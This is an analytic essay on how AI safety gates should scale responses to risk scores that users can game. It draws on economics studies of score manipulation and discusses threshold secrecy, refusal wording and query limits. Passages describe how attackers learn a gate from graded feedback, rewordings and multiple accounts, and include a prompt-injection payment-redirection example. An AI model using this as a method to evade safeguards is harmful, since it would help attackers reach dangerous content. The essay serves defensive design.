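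The researchers tested the result on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, partial answers still improved safety on dual-use prompts, but overall safety on malicious ones stayed about the same.

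Models trained to give partial answers tended to produce less harmful answers when they failed. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, both models were equally safe on these prompts, but the one trained to give partial answers scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

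One reason to treat the automatic safety scores with caution is that the grader applied OpenAI's policy, which the company had rewritten to allow general information on many risky topics, so a general answer could count as safe by definition. The human ratings are better evidence because the reviewers never saw the policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of answers from the model trained on partial answers as safe, compared with 87% from its controlled counterpart. They found it more helpful than the counterpart in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

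Judging the answer instead of the user's apparent intent should also make gaming less rewarding. Given the terse pyrotechnics request that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the technical details and offered a checklist of questions for the supplier instead. An arsonist gains less from sounding like an engineer if engineers don't get those details either. The stage technician is worse off, though, because he gets less help than o3 would have given him.

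General answers fared less well in an independent test by Uppaal and colleagues, who sorted 20 models' answers to dual-use requests by the kind of help they gave. General answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 52% for direct answers and 19% for answers that recast the request as a safer task. The researchers explain that a general answer can still reveal how something works or where its weak points are.

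The models chose how to answer and may have reserved general answers for riskier requests, so the figures don't show that removing detail makes an answer more dangerous. An unsafe general answer may also do less damage than an unsafe direct one, as OpenAI's severity ratings suggest. Still, if a gate's middle level is unsafe more than half the time, harm may not rise gradually even though access does.

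Recasting looks like the better middle level. When a model answered both the harmless and the dual-use version of a task safely, its helpfulness score was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest users therefore seem to lose little from a good safe answer, but getting the model to give one is difficult. When Uppaal and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the prompts it had answered unsafely, it often identified them as calling for a limited answer or a refusal.

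In biology, the size of the harm is still unknown. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that nine models refused fewer than half of its dual-use biology prompts and partly helped with at least 10% of them. Those partial answers ranged from a full laboratory protocol with a disclaimer to harmless information on a related subject. Counting both as the same level of access would make the rate of partial help meaningless.

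*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It keeps the same refusal boundary but steers refusals towards explanations and safe alternatives, which gives honest users something useful without allowing more risky content.

### Many partial answers

A partial answer that does little harm alone may do more in combination with others. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every answer is acceptable but the collected answers break the rules. The slope condition doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that users have no reason to disguise a single request. A user who collects five partial answers, each worth 0.2, could gain as much as from one full answer without lowering any risk score if the answers are all different, but only 0.2 if they repeat each other.

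Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argue that safety depends on the total information an attacker gains across answers, and prove that limiting this total also makes a model less useful to honest people. An attacker can gather information under a strict binary gate too, through requests that fall below its threshold, but a graded response adds to the total by giving some help with requests the gate would have refused.

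The gate could base access on what a user has already received, so that a fifth partial answer on the same subject is harder to get than the first. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers defences of this kind, which record each user's requests and answers and block the user if the record as a whole points to misuse. A legitimate researcher who spends weeks on one dangerous subject could build up a similar record. An attacker can also try to avoid the defence by switching accounts, because each record is tied to an account.

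## How strongly should the response depend on a score that users can shift?

If users can lower their risk score by a few points with almost no effort, some will do so even when safeguards tighten only gradually as the score rises. The designer then has to decide how much gaming to accept in exchange for using the information in the score.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analysed this choice with search engines, lenders and colleges in mind. They found that a designer should make the response depend less on the score than her data seem to justify.

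### Users who differ in how much they game

Users in this model want a high score, so for an AI gate it helps to turn the risk score upside down and think of it as a harmlessness score. Each user has a natural action, η, which is their natural score on this scale, and a gaming ability, γ. The score that the designer sees is

x = η + mβγ.

The sensitivity β is the amount by which access changes for each point of score, and m measures how easy the score is to shift in general. The designer then gives access of

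y = βx + β₀,

where β₀ raises or lowers everyone's access by the same amount. She wants y to equal η, and her loss is the average squared difference between them. The model therefore treats the natural score as a perfect guide to how much help a request deserves, and gaming is the only thing that spoils it.

The formula for x follows if a user maximises y − (x − η)²/(2mγ), which is access minus an effort that grows with the square of the shift. The user raises the score by mβγ, beyond which the added access is no longer worth the added effort. Gaming ability, γ, can represent skill or how badly the user wants the answer. An attacker who values an answer ten times as much as other users would have ten times their γ.

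Gaming makes the score less informative only because some users game it more than others. If everyone raised their score by 2 points, the designer could subtract 2 and lose no information. But suppose m = 1, and a programmer with a natural action of 4 never games, while an attacker has a natural action of 2 and a gaming ability of 2. If β is 1, both score 4 and the designer can't tell them apart. If the designer relies less on the score and sets β to 0.5, the score becomes more informative, because the attacker raises his by only 1 point, to 3, while the programmer's stays at 4.

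### Lost information and misallocation

Frankel and Kartik split the designer's loss into two parts. Lost information is the error that would remain even if she interpreted the gamed scores as well as possible. Misallocation is the extra error from not acting on that best interpretation.

The simplest case to calculate is one in which gaming ability has nothing to do with the natural action, and m²Var(γ) = Var(η). This means that at β = 1, gaming shifts vary as much from user to user as natural actions do. With the best choice of β₀, the loss as a share of Var(η) is

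(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from responding too weakly to real differences between requests. The second is the error from responding to differences in how much users game their scores. It contains β to the fourth power because a higher β makes users shift their scores further and gives them more access for each point of shift, and the loss squares the combined effect.

| Rule | β | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
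| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimum | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Fixed point | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Take the score at face value | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Taking the score at face value would work perfectly if no users gamed it. When users do game it, this approach is no better here than giving everyone the same access. If the shifts from gaming varied three times as much, it would be nine times worse than equal access.

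A company that starts at β = 1 and retrains on what users send would move to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settle at the fixed point of 0.682. A designer who commits in advance to 0.590, the Stackelberg equilibrium among straight-line rules, cuts the remaining loss by another 9%. So in this example, most of the improvement comes from adapting to gaming, and anticipating how users will respond adds a modest amount.

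Setting β slightly below the fixed point reduces gaming and adds almost no misallocation, because misallocation is zero at the fixed point. If β drops from 0.682 to 0.65, lost information falls by 0.021 and misallocation rises by only 0.004. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best β is always positive and lower than any positive fixed point. When gaming ability and natural action are unrelated, the best β is at most about 21% below the fixed point, however severe the gaming.

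### Why a flat rule is hard to keep

Once users have adapted to a β of 0.590, the designer will infer from her new data that she should raise it to 0.74. She would be right if users kept sending the same scores, because her loss would then fall from 0.289 to 0.258. But users would respond to the change by gaming the score more, and her loss would rise to about 0.37, which is worse than at the fixed point.

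An AI company could make this mistake during ordinary maintenance, or by retraining a ramp on scores that users haven't gamed. To avoid it, the company would have to judge a new gate by the requests that arrive after its release, or keep the existing, flatter gate even though the new one does better in every offline test.

Competition may make it harder to underuse a score. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank among many gains little by underusing credit scores, because borrowers' behaviour depends on what all the banks do. They therefore expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point. The same could happen to AI companies if attackers write disguises that work on several companies' models. A company that alone made its safeguards depend less on the score would then see nearly as much gaming as before, and would itself bear the harm from misallocating safeguards.

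### If attackers are the better gamers

So far, we have assumed that users' ability to game the score is unrelated to what they want. That seems unlikely for an AI safeguard, since people with harmful requests have the most reason to learn how to disguise them. In the model, this would be a negative correlation between η and γ. Frankel and Kartik suggest that fake product reviews work this way, because sellers who are willing to buy reviews may also cut corners on quality.

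The table gives the results for three correlations, calculated from their formulas with everything else as before.

| Correlation between harmlessness and gaming ability | β at the fixed point | Loss | Best β | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.529 | 0.56 | 0.430 |
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.151 | 0.61 | 0.145 |

A positive correlation does little damage because gaming mostly raises the scores of people who deserve more access. When the correlation is negative, gaming brings the scores of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones, and the loss is much larger under either rule. Commitment also helps more, cutting the loss by 19% when the correlation is −0.5 but by less than 4% when it is 0.5. In the most extreme case that Frankel and Kartik describe, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the score, while the optimum is nearly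 perfect.

A gate should sometimes be steeper when attackers game more. Mild gaming squeezes the scores of harmful and harmless requests closer together without changing their order much, so the designer should stretch them out again. For example, if gaming shifts at β = 1 vary a fifth as much as natural actions and the correlation is −0.8, the best β is about 1.14. This is lower than the fixed point, about 1.20, but higher than the best β without gaming.

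The correlation for chatbots is also less certain than it looks. Security researchers and other professionals who are often refused get plenty of practice at wording requests, and many attackers are careless. A company would have to measure the correlation, and I know of no reason to expect it to be the same in cybersecurity as in biology.

### Harm is lopsided

Squared loss penalizes too much access as heavily as too little. This is reasonable for a search engine that ranks a website two places too high or too low, but not for a safeguard that controls access to instructions for an attack.

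A flat rule, by design, gives the most harmful requests more access than their harm warrants. With β at 0.590, a request 3 units more harmful than average gets only 1.77 units less access than average, if its author has average gaming ability. This error is acceptable in the model because the flat rule yields better information about everyone else. But if one such answer could do enormous damage, no improvement in average accuracy would make up for it.

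Lowering β₀ reduces everyone's access, which protects against the worst requests but also takes help away from honest users. In the model, those who never game already lose some access, because the designer sets β₀ to cancel out the average amount of gaming, and they take this deduction without having gained anything from gaming. If m and average gaming ability are both 1, the deduction is 1 unit at β = 1, 0.47 at the fixed point and 0.35 at the optimum. Honest users who don't game therefore have their own reason to prefer a flatter rule.

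A company could instead use a gentle slope for most requests and refuse the most dangerous ones outright. Frankel and Kartik's result covers only straight lines, so it doesn't show the best point at which to start refusing. The switch would also create a cutoff, which would give users just past it a reason to game their scores.

The advice to flatten can also reverse if the designer values what users do to raise their scores. A college might want students who are good at studying for a test, because the same skill helps them later. In the uncorrelated case with m = 1, the best rule becomes steeper than the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to match. An AI company has no reason to reward skill at disguise, but some users will respond to a gate by asking for something safer, and a steeper slope encourages this.

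### Discount what is easiest to fake

A risk score usually combines many features of a request, and users can shift some of them far more easily than others. Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on the features that are easiest to shift. In a credit score, that could mean putting more weight on how long someone has had credit and less on how much of it they are using this month.

A gate should probably give less weight to the user's stated purpose, since a user can make up a false one in a single sentence. The requested output is harder to fake. An attacker who needs a working exploit can say it's for coursework, but he still has to ask for the exploit.

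Frankel and Kartik also describe 2020 work by Ian Ball, in which people can differ in natural action and gaming ability on each feature separately. Ball mainly asks how to weight the features in a single score when whoever produces the score can't control how others use it. An AI company could be in this position if one team trains the estimator and another sets the gate. Ball's scorer can reduce gaming by committing to the weights, even though the decision-maker always makes the best use of the resulting score. He also finds that, under certain conditions, a designer who can commit to the final decision should respond less to every feature than she would at the fixed point.

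Ordinary statistical methods can do the opposite of this advice. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a decision based on three behaviours, of which the most informative was also the easiest to fake. Half the simulated people could fake all three ten times as easily as the other half. An ordinary regression gave the most informative behaviour a weight of 3.01 and the other two 0.10 each. Its average squared error was 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to the rule.

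Retraining didn't help. The rule kept switching between relying heavily on the first behaviour and almost ignoring it, and its error was still above 1,000 after a thousand rounds. A rule fitted to the behaviour it would provoke had weights of 0.29, 0.50 and −0.01. Its error was 7.3 on the original data, which would have looked terrible in a normal accuracy test, but only 6.9 when people responded to it. The researchers chose these numbers to show a case in which gaming matters a lot, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about real systems.

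They also tried LASSO, a common method that shrinks all the weights in a model and drops the least useful features. In a simulation with two features, it dropped the one that was hard to fake because the other predicted better in the old data. Shrinking all the weights doesn't solve the problem if the remaining weight is on the feature that is easier to fake.

### A test on Kenyan phone users

Björkegren and colleagues then tested their approach on real people in Kenya. Many lenders there decide how much to lend by analysing how applicants use their phones, and borrowers have learned to game this analysis. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners through a research centre in Nairobi and installed an app on their phones that recorded more than 1,000 measures of use, such as the number of calls and texts.

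Björkegren and colleagues first measured how much effort each behaviour took to shift. In some weeks the app offered participants a random reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, and in others they received a flat payment whatever they did. The estimates in their 2026 online appendix imply that a reward of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 extra texts in a week, but to make only about two extra calls and receive about one. Complicated patterns, such as how much the length of someone's calls varies, were harder to shift than simple averages.

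People also differed a lot in how easily they could change their behaviour, as Frankel and Kartik's model assumes. Those who described themselves as good with technology found it easier, but the data the researchers recorded left most of the variation unexplained. A designer would therefore struggle to correct for each user's gaming ability.

In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary LASSO rule or to one designed to account for gaming. They also randomised whether participants saw the formula and had sliders to work out what different behaviour would earn them.

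Disclosing the formula made the ordinary rules perform 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the rules designed to account for gaming 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2 points). This is the best field evidence that a designer can measure in advance how much effort gaming takes and use that to build a more robust rule. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a flatter response overall and how much from moving weight to behaviours that are harder to fake, because the new rules made both changes.

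The robust rule also lost little accuracy when the formula was secret. The appendix gives the fitted behaviour model's predictions for two rules that guess income. With the formula secret, the typical error was $3.57 for the ordinary rule and $3.58 for the robust one. With the formula disclosed, it was $3.88 and $3.59. For intelligence, the two rules were almost equally accurate even after disclosure, so the benefit depends on what the designer is trying to predict.

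A rule that estimated effort from hypothetical survey questions instead of paid challenges had a predicted error of $3.64 for income after disclosure. This approach gave most of the benefit for much less work, so rough estimates of which features are easy to fake may be good enough for a company that can't run a long experiment.

Gaming can help a designer if the people the designer wants to find are better at it. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenyan paper by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), includes a simulation in which even an ordinary rule predicted better after people gamed it, because ease of gaming was correlated with the outcome the designer wanted to find. An AI company probably faces the opposite situation, in which riskier users find it easier to game the score.

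### A cutoff in Colombia

Researchers paid the participants in Kenya to game a score, whereas in Colombia the incentive came from a real welfare system. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) studies a poverty score that the Colombian government introduced in the 1990s to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. Interviewers asked families about housing, utilities, education and income, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less, so people wanted a low score, as they do with an AI gate.

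The researchers examined records of about 18 million people in towns and cities from 1994 to 2003. At first, the number of people at each score changed smoothly around the cutoff of 47. Some time after July 1997, the government gave local officials the scoring formula. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

Camacho and Conover ruled out several innocent explanations. The formula itself doesn't produce more scores just below 47. Colombia had a recession in 1999, but separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no effect on anyone's benefits, showed no jump at the cutoff. Interviewers also hadn't simply moved on to poorer neighbourhoods.

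Much of the gaming seems to have come from officials rather than families. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, the researchers found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them were below the cutoff. The jump was larger where elections for mayor were closer, which fits the idea that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. It tended to be smaller where newspapers and community organisations could monitor them.

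By a rough calculation, about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. These changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret.

The theory needs correcting to account for the 45,000 scores of 31. A user who has to work for every point should stop at exactly 47, but an official who has found one set of answers that works can copy it with no extra effort, even if it overshoots by 16 points. Ready-made jailbreaks may work in the same way, in which case the cluster of scores just below a cutoff would show only part of the gaming.

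### A slope in American health insurance

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, is an example without a cutoff. Members can get their cover through private insurers, and the government pays these insurers more for patients with higher risk scores. The scores depend on the diagnoses doctors record, and are meant to stop insurers from seeking out only healthy people. But they also give insurers a reason to have doctors record as many diagnoses as possible, which is known as upcoding.

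In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments to doctors. They tracked average risk scores among older people as private plans gained market share, because a direct comparison of the two groups could be skewed if sicker or healthier people prefer one kind of cover. Average scores rose, and worsening health didn't account for the rise.

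UT News' *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015) reports an early version of the work and attributes the range of 6% to 16% to differences between plans. The highest scores came from the insurers most closely integrated with doctors, such as doctor-owned ones, which can presumably get extra diagnoses recorded more easily.

Overpayment is hard to fix because plans inflate their scores by different amounts. If every plan inflated its scores by 11%, the government could cut payments to match and pay the right amount. But if it made the same cut when one plan inflated by 16% and another by 6%, it would overpay the first by about 4.5% and underpay the second by about as much. This is the loss of information in Frankel and Kartik's model, and it hurts the plan that games less. Geruso's advice to regulators also matches theirs. He told UT News that the payment formula should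 give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate.

### Cutoffs, slopes and chatbots

Under the Colombian cutoff, a family with a score of 60 could get the whole benefit with a false score of 47, but lowering its score to 59 gained it nothing. Medicare uses a slope, so it pays an insurer more for any diagnosis that raises a patient's score, whether the patient is nearly healthy or already very ill. A slope therefore gives more people a reason to game the score, but each of them gains less. An insurer that overstates a patient's score by 10% gets roughly 10% too much money for that patient.

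We can't tell from these cases which design loses more to gaming, because the people involved, the size of the rewards and the chance of getting caught all differed. The cases do suggest that gaming is harder to notice on a slope than at a cutoff. Camacho and Conover could see the jump at 47 in a graph of the scores, whereas Geruso and Layton needed a comparison with patients whose scores didn't affect payments.

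An AI company with a graded response would face the same difficulty. With a binary gate, it could look for a cluster of requests just below the threshold, although users who don't know the threshold might not produce one. In Colombia, the cluster appeared only after officials had the formula. With a graded response, the company would need a comparison group of similar requests whose scores didn't affect the answers, from users who knew this. Such requests are hard to collect safely if some of them are dangerous.

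People can also learn faster with a chatbot than in any of the three cases. The Kenyan participants had about a week to respond to each rule, and most Colombian households had a single interview. An attacker can compare dozens of wordings on a chatbot in an afternoon, so estimates of effort based on a first attempt would probably be too high.

Averages are also less informative for AI. A welfare agency or health insurer can absorb a moderate number of mistakes, so it can reasonably measure the damage as a share of its budget. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who spent several months studying a digital lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. One such person hardly affects the average accuracy of a lending rule, but could be the most important user for a safeguard against cyberattacks or biological weapons to stop.

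The largest obstacle to applying the method is that an AI company rarely learns which response each user should have received. The Kenyan team could ask participants about their income, and the Colombian researchers could check the scores against independent surveys. A company that answers "find vulnerabilities in my code" usually never learns whose code it was. It can have experts label how dangerous a request looks, but they read the same text, which the user may have disguised. Without a more reliable way to check its scores, the company can't tell how much of their variation comes from gaming, so it can't calculate the best β.

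## Should users be able to see how the safeguard responds?

The basic case for secrecy is that people can't tailor their behavior to a rule they don't know. Colombian officials began moving poverty scores below the cutoff once they had the formula, and gaming by Kenyan phone users made an ordinary rule less effective when they could see how it worked.

A company can also hide that a safeguard acted at all, as Anthropic did with one safeguard on Claude Fable 5 before reversing the decision. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials of hidden filtering with 200,000 users of the social network Nextdoor. The filtering made offensive content less visible, but users kept visiting and posting as before and wrote just as much offensive content. They hadn't noticed the filtering, so they had no reason to adapt to it. An attacker,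 however, can discover that an exploit was deliberately weakened by running it and seeing it fail, while a student may never find out that an explanation was weakened. Hidden weakening may therefore fool honest beginners for longer than it fools experts.

Secrecy also stops honest users from correcting mistakes. If the programmer knew that the gate had not established who owned the code, he could attach his project files. Participants in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study of online moderation, complained that vague rules and unexplained decisions leave users confused, and that outside experts can't suggest improvements to a system they can't see. Even vetted users can struggle to work out what a safeguard requires. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in July 2026 that security professionals verified by OpenAI or Anthropic complained that the same request could get a full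 answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days.

Another objection to secrecy from Hardt and colleagues is that outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. Users then keep gaming it, using their best guess at the rule.

### When users have to guess

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a company that tightens its rule to counter gaming and keeps the rule secret, but assumes that users will respond as if they knew it. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the error rate when the rule is hidden minus the error rate when the same rule is public.

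A small mistake about the threshold can keep most harmless requests from being answered. In the worked example, users have a reach of 5, requests above 7 are harmful, and the threshold is 2. If users think the threshold is 2.5, everyone who games stops half a point short, and the gate refuses them all. The real and imagined rules differ only for scores between 2 and 2.5, where 7% of harmless requests lie, but the mistake denies an answer to every honest user between 2 and 7, which is 71% of harmless requests. If users think the threshold is 1.5, they lower their scores further than necessary, and only honest users between 6.5 and 7 lose out, because they wrongly conclude that gaming isn't worth trying.

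Secrecy can also help the designer. If a threshold of 7 is public, attackers who game their scores all get past it. If the threshold is hidden and they think it is 7.5, they stop lowering their scores half a point too soon, and the gate refuses them. In this case, everyone the gate refuses is an attacker. Ghalme and colleagues note that a hidden rule designed without considering gaming can sometimes outperform the best public rule. So a company that has already tightened its threshold to allow for gaming may have the most to lose by hiding it.

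The paper's main theorem gives a condition under which secrecy always hurts. In the model, secrecy changes verdicts only from yes to no. Refusing an unqualified person corrects one of the public rule's mistakes, so secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the public rule makes. If secrecy changes the verdict for more than twice that many people, most of them must be qualified, and the error rate rises. If it affects fewer people, secrecy may help or hurt.

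The researchers simulated hiding the rule, using 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper. Each applicant inferred the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points and led to the rejection of about half of the qualified applicants whom the public rule would have accepted. When each applicant had seen 4,096 results, the error rate was still about 4 points higher.

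In another experiment, simulated applicants learned from their contacts in Prosper's real social network. One applicant would have got a loan with her original application. But nearly all her contacts had failed to get loans, so she changed her application, and the rule rejected it.

Attackers who share results with each other probably have the most evidence about how an AI safeguard responds. A programmer who gets one unexplained refusal has only that result to learn from. Honest users who never try to game the risk score aren't harmed by misjudging the threshold, because they aren't aiming for it, but they still can't tell what to clarify.

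### Revealing part of the rule

A designer can also disclose partial information about the rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), users start with beliefs about which rules are likely, and the designer can truthfully rule some of them out. For example, a technology firm might tell applicants which topics its interview covers without revealing the questions.

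In one example, users' natural scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, a high score is good, and only users at 1.9 or above are qualified. A user gains 1 from a yes and loses 1 for each point they add to their score. Under the best public threshold, which is 2, everyone with a natural score above 1 raises it to 2, and only 55% of the verdicts are correct.

Now suppose users know only that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2, and think 1.8 is 90% likely. Going from 1.8 to 2 would cost 0.2 and raise their chance of a yes by only 0.1, so unqualified users go no further than 1.8. Qualified users are already above 1.9, so they have less than 0.1 to go and continue to 2. Because the threshold is in fact 2, every verdict is correct.

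This depends on users getting only one try, but chatbot users can usually try again. An unqualified user who reaches 1.8 and gets a no now knows that the threshold is 2, and can go another 0.2 to get a yes worth 1. If everyone in that position tries again, all users above 0.9 get through and only half of the verdicts are correct, which is worse than with a public threshold.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody games if users think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range at least as wide as their reach. In the worked example, if users know only that the threshold is between 2 and 7, lowering a score by one point within that range raises the chance of a full answer by a fifth. That is worth 0.2 but takes effort worth 0.2, so users gain nothing by it. They face the same odds as under the ramp, but the designer can put the real threshold at 7, so every harmless request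 gets a full answer and every harmful one is refused. No public gate in the example does as well with so little effort from honest users.

A narrower range still helps. Suppose the company announces that the threshold is between 2 and 4, and it is really 4. Users who game the score aim for 2 to be safe, so attackers above 7 give up, just as they would with a public threshold of 2. Honest users who never game the score now get full answers up to 4, so the gate refuses 43% of their harmless requests instead of 71%.

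It is hard to keep users uncertain about the threshold. If an attacker gets a full answer to a request that he knows would score about 6, he learns that the threshold is at least 6. If his natural score is 8, he can then lower it to 6 and get an answer worth 1 for 0.4. The attacker with a reach of 50 points would game the score even without learning this.

Cohen and colleagues find that the best disclosure policy depends on whether it matters more to avoid refusing qualified users or admitting unqualified ones. Full disclosure minimises the share of qualified users who are wrongly refused, provided the rule is a threshold on a single score and is at least as strict as the true cutoff. Telling users nothing never lets in more unqualified users than telling them everything. But partial disclosure can keep out an unqualified user who would get in under either of those policies. In one example,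 users learn that the strictest of three possible thresholds has been ruled out, and an unqualified user then raises his score only enough to pass the most lenient one, which is too little to get in.

These results favour hiding the exact threshold of an AI gate, because one harmful answer can do far more damage than one mistaken refusal. The case for hiding it weakens as an attacker gets more attempts.

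### What a response gives away

Users can learn something about the rule from each of a gate's responses. A binary gate reveals at most one bit per query, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a gate with four levels reveals at most two. If users could set their scores exactly, seven yes-or-no answers would locate a threshold on the 10-point scale to within a tenth of a point, because each answer would halve the remaining range. In practice they can't see their scores, so they need more queries.

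A graded gate helps a user who is far from the threshold more than the difference between one bit and two suggests. Suppose a binary gate has its threshold at a risk score of 2. A four-level gate gives full access up to 2, two-thirds access up to 4.5, and one-third access up to 7, and refuses requests above that. A user sends a request and three rewordings of it without seeing their scores.

| Version | Hidden score | Binary gate | Four-level gate |
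| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9.0 | Refusal | Refusal |
| First rewording | 9.4 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Second rewording | 8.7 | Refusal | Refusal |
| Third rewording | 6.5 | Refusal | One-third access |

The binary gate returns four identical refusals, so the user can't tell that the third rewording got more than a third of the way to the threshold. The four-level gate shows this immediately.

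Attackers learn from refusals, as Man, Shang and colleagues point out in *FORK* (2026). Richer feedback generally lowers the number of queries they need. The average information in a response, in bits, is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible response. If an attacker expects the binary gate to refuse 95% of his rewordings, a response gives him 0.29 bits on average, because it is usually the refusal he expected. If he expects the four-level gate to refuse 60%, give one-third access to 25%, two-thirds access to 10% and full access to 5%, a response gives him about 1.5 bits on average, roughly five times as much.

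This weakens the case for the ramp from 2 to 7. That ramp was just shallow enough to deter gaming when lowering a score by a point took 0.2 of effort under either gate. If the extra feedback makes a suitable disguise easier to find and halves that effort to 0.1, each point on the ramp still brings 0.2 of access. An attacker at 10 can then get full access by lowering his score to 2, which takes 0.8 of effort. Under the binary gate, where the feedback is poorer and each point still takes 0.2, he would give up. A designer who wants a ramp therefore has to base its slope on how much effort gaming takes once users can see the graded responses.

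Users may misread a graded response, though, because it takes some expertise to tell whether an answer contains half or two-thirds of what the model could have said. A notice that a weaker model is answering is much less ambiguous.

### Explaining a refusal

Even a plain refusal can reveal more than how the safeguard works. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities*, published in October 2026, describes how guardrails meant to stop attackers can point defenders to security problems. If a safeguard reacts to only one part of a program, that part may deserve a closer look. An attacker with the same code could presumably draw the same conclusion, and a safeguard that only allows or refuses requests wouldn't prevent this.

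The wording of a refusal can also reveal which part of the system refused. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the gate replaced the model's answer with a fixed text, so the researchers could separate the gate's refusals from the model's own by looking for an exact match. Users who know the text can tell the two apart in the same way.

Man and colleagues studied AI agents that act for a user through tools such as a banking system, while a guardrail checks each action. They measured what the guardrail's explanations reveal. In their example, a user asks an agent to adjust his rent payment according to his landlord's notices. A notice raises the rent by €100, but an attacker has added an instruction to send the money to a different account. The guardrail blocks the payment and gives a message that both the agent and the attacker can read.

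If the message says only that the request can't go through, the attack fails but the rent amount stays wrong. Explaining what evidence is needed to approve a new recipient would tell the attacker what to fake. A better message says that the user asked to change the amount, not the recipient. The agent can then correct the payment, and the attacker doesn't learn of any requirement he could meet with fake evidence.

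The researchers tested these kinds of message against an attacker who read every message and adapted. With a fixed message, attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time and the agent completed 58.6% of the users' real tasks. Explanations written under general instructions not to reveal too much raised attack success to 39.3%, but raised task completion by only 1.5 percentage points. The researchers then developed the guardrail's written guidance by repeatedly testing it against an attacker who also learned. With this guidance, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time and the agent completed 68.4% of tasks.

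Part of that improvement came from better decisions about what to block. A second comparison, with a stronger guardrail model, isolated the effect of the messages. When the guardrail used the learned guidance to decide what to block but sent a fixed message, the agent completed 60.1% of tasks. Adding the learned messages raised this to 86.1%, while attack success stayed at about 22%. So a company can sometimes help honest users while still withholding information from attackers.

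This depended on a protected record of what the real user had asked for, and on the attacker being someone other than that user. A chatbot company usually has to explain a refusal to the person it suspects. If the chatbot says "You didn't say that you own this code", an attacker learns which lie to add. If it says "I can list the flaws and explain how to fix them, but I won't write an exploit", the programmer learns what he can get, and neither of them learns a phrase that unlocks more. It seems right to tell users what level of help they can get and how to verify an account, but to keep the score and the features behind it secret.

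### Making it harder to learn from responses

With fewer levels, each response reveals less, but moving to the next level gains an attacker more access. Suppose the designer merges the two middle levels into one that gives half access between 2 and 7. A response then reveals at most 1.6 bits instead of 2. But attackers just above 7 can gain half access instead of a third, so attackers with natural scores up to 9.5 have a reason to game, up from 8.7. An honest user at 3 gets half access instead of two-thirds, while one at 6 gets more than before.

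With delayed enforcement, a company records suspicious requests and acts against the account later, so the user can't easily tell which request triggered the action. In the meantime, the model may go on giving harmful answers. This might be acceptable for spam, but not when a single answer could help someone build a weapon. The company could still refuse the most dangerous requests immediately, although those refusals would reveal something about how the safeguard works. The delay also hurts honest users, because somebody who loses an account days after an innocent request has little idea what to explain. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large social platforms to tell authors when they remove or demote their content.

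Limiting repeated queries can hinder attackers more than honest users, who often need fewer attempts. Suppose each rewording has a 1% chance of getting an attacker through and a 30% chance of clearing up an honest user's mistaken refusal, independently of earlier attempts. With 400 attempts, the attacker has a 98% chance of success. A limit of 10 cuts this to 10%, while the honest user still has a 97% chance. A limit of 3 would cut the honest user's chance to 66%. But an attacker with ten accounts gets 100 attempts under the limit of 10, which raises the chance of success to 63%. The gate would also have to recognise rewordings of the same request, or it would limit people who simply ask a lot of questions.

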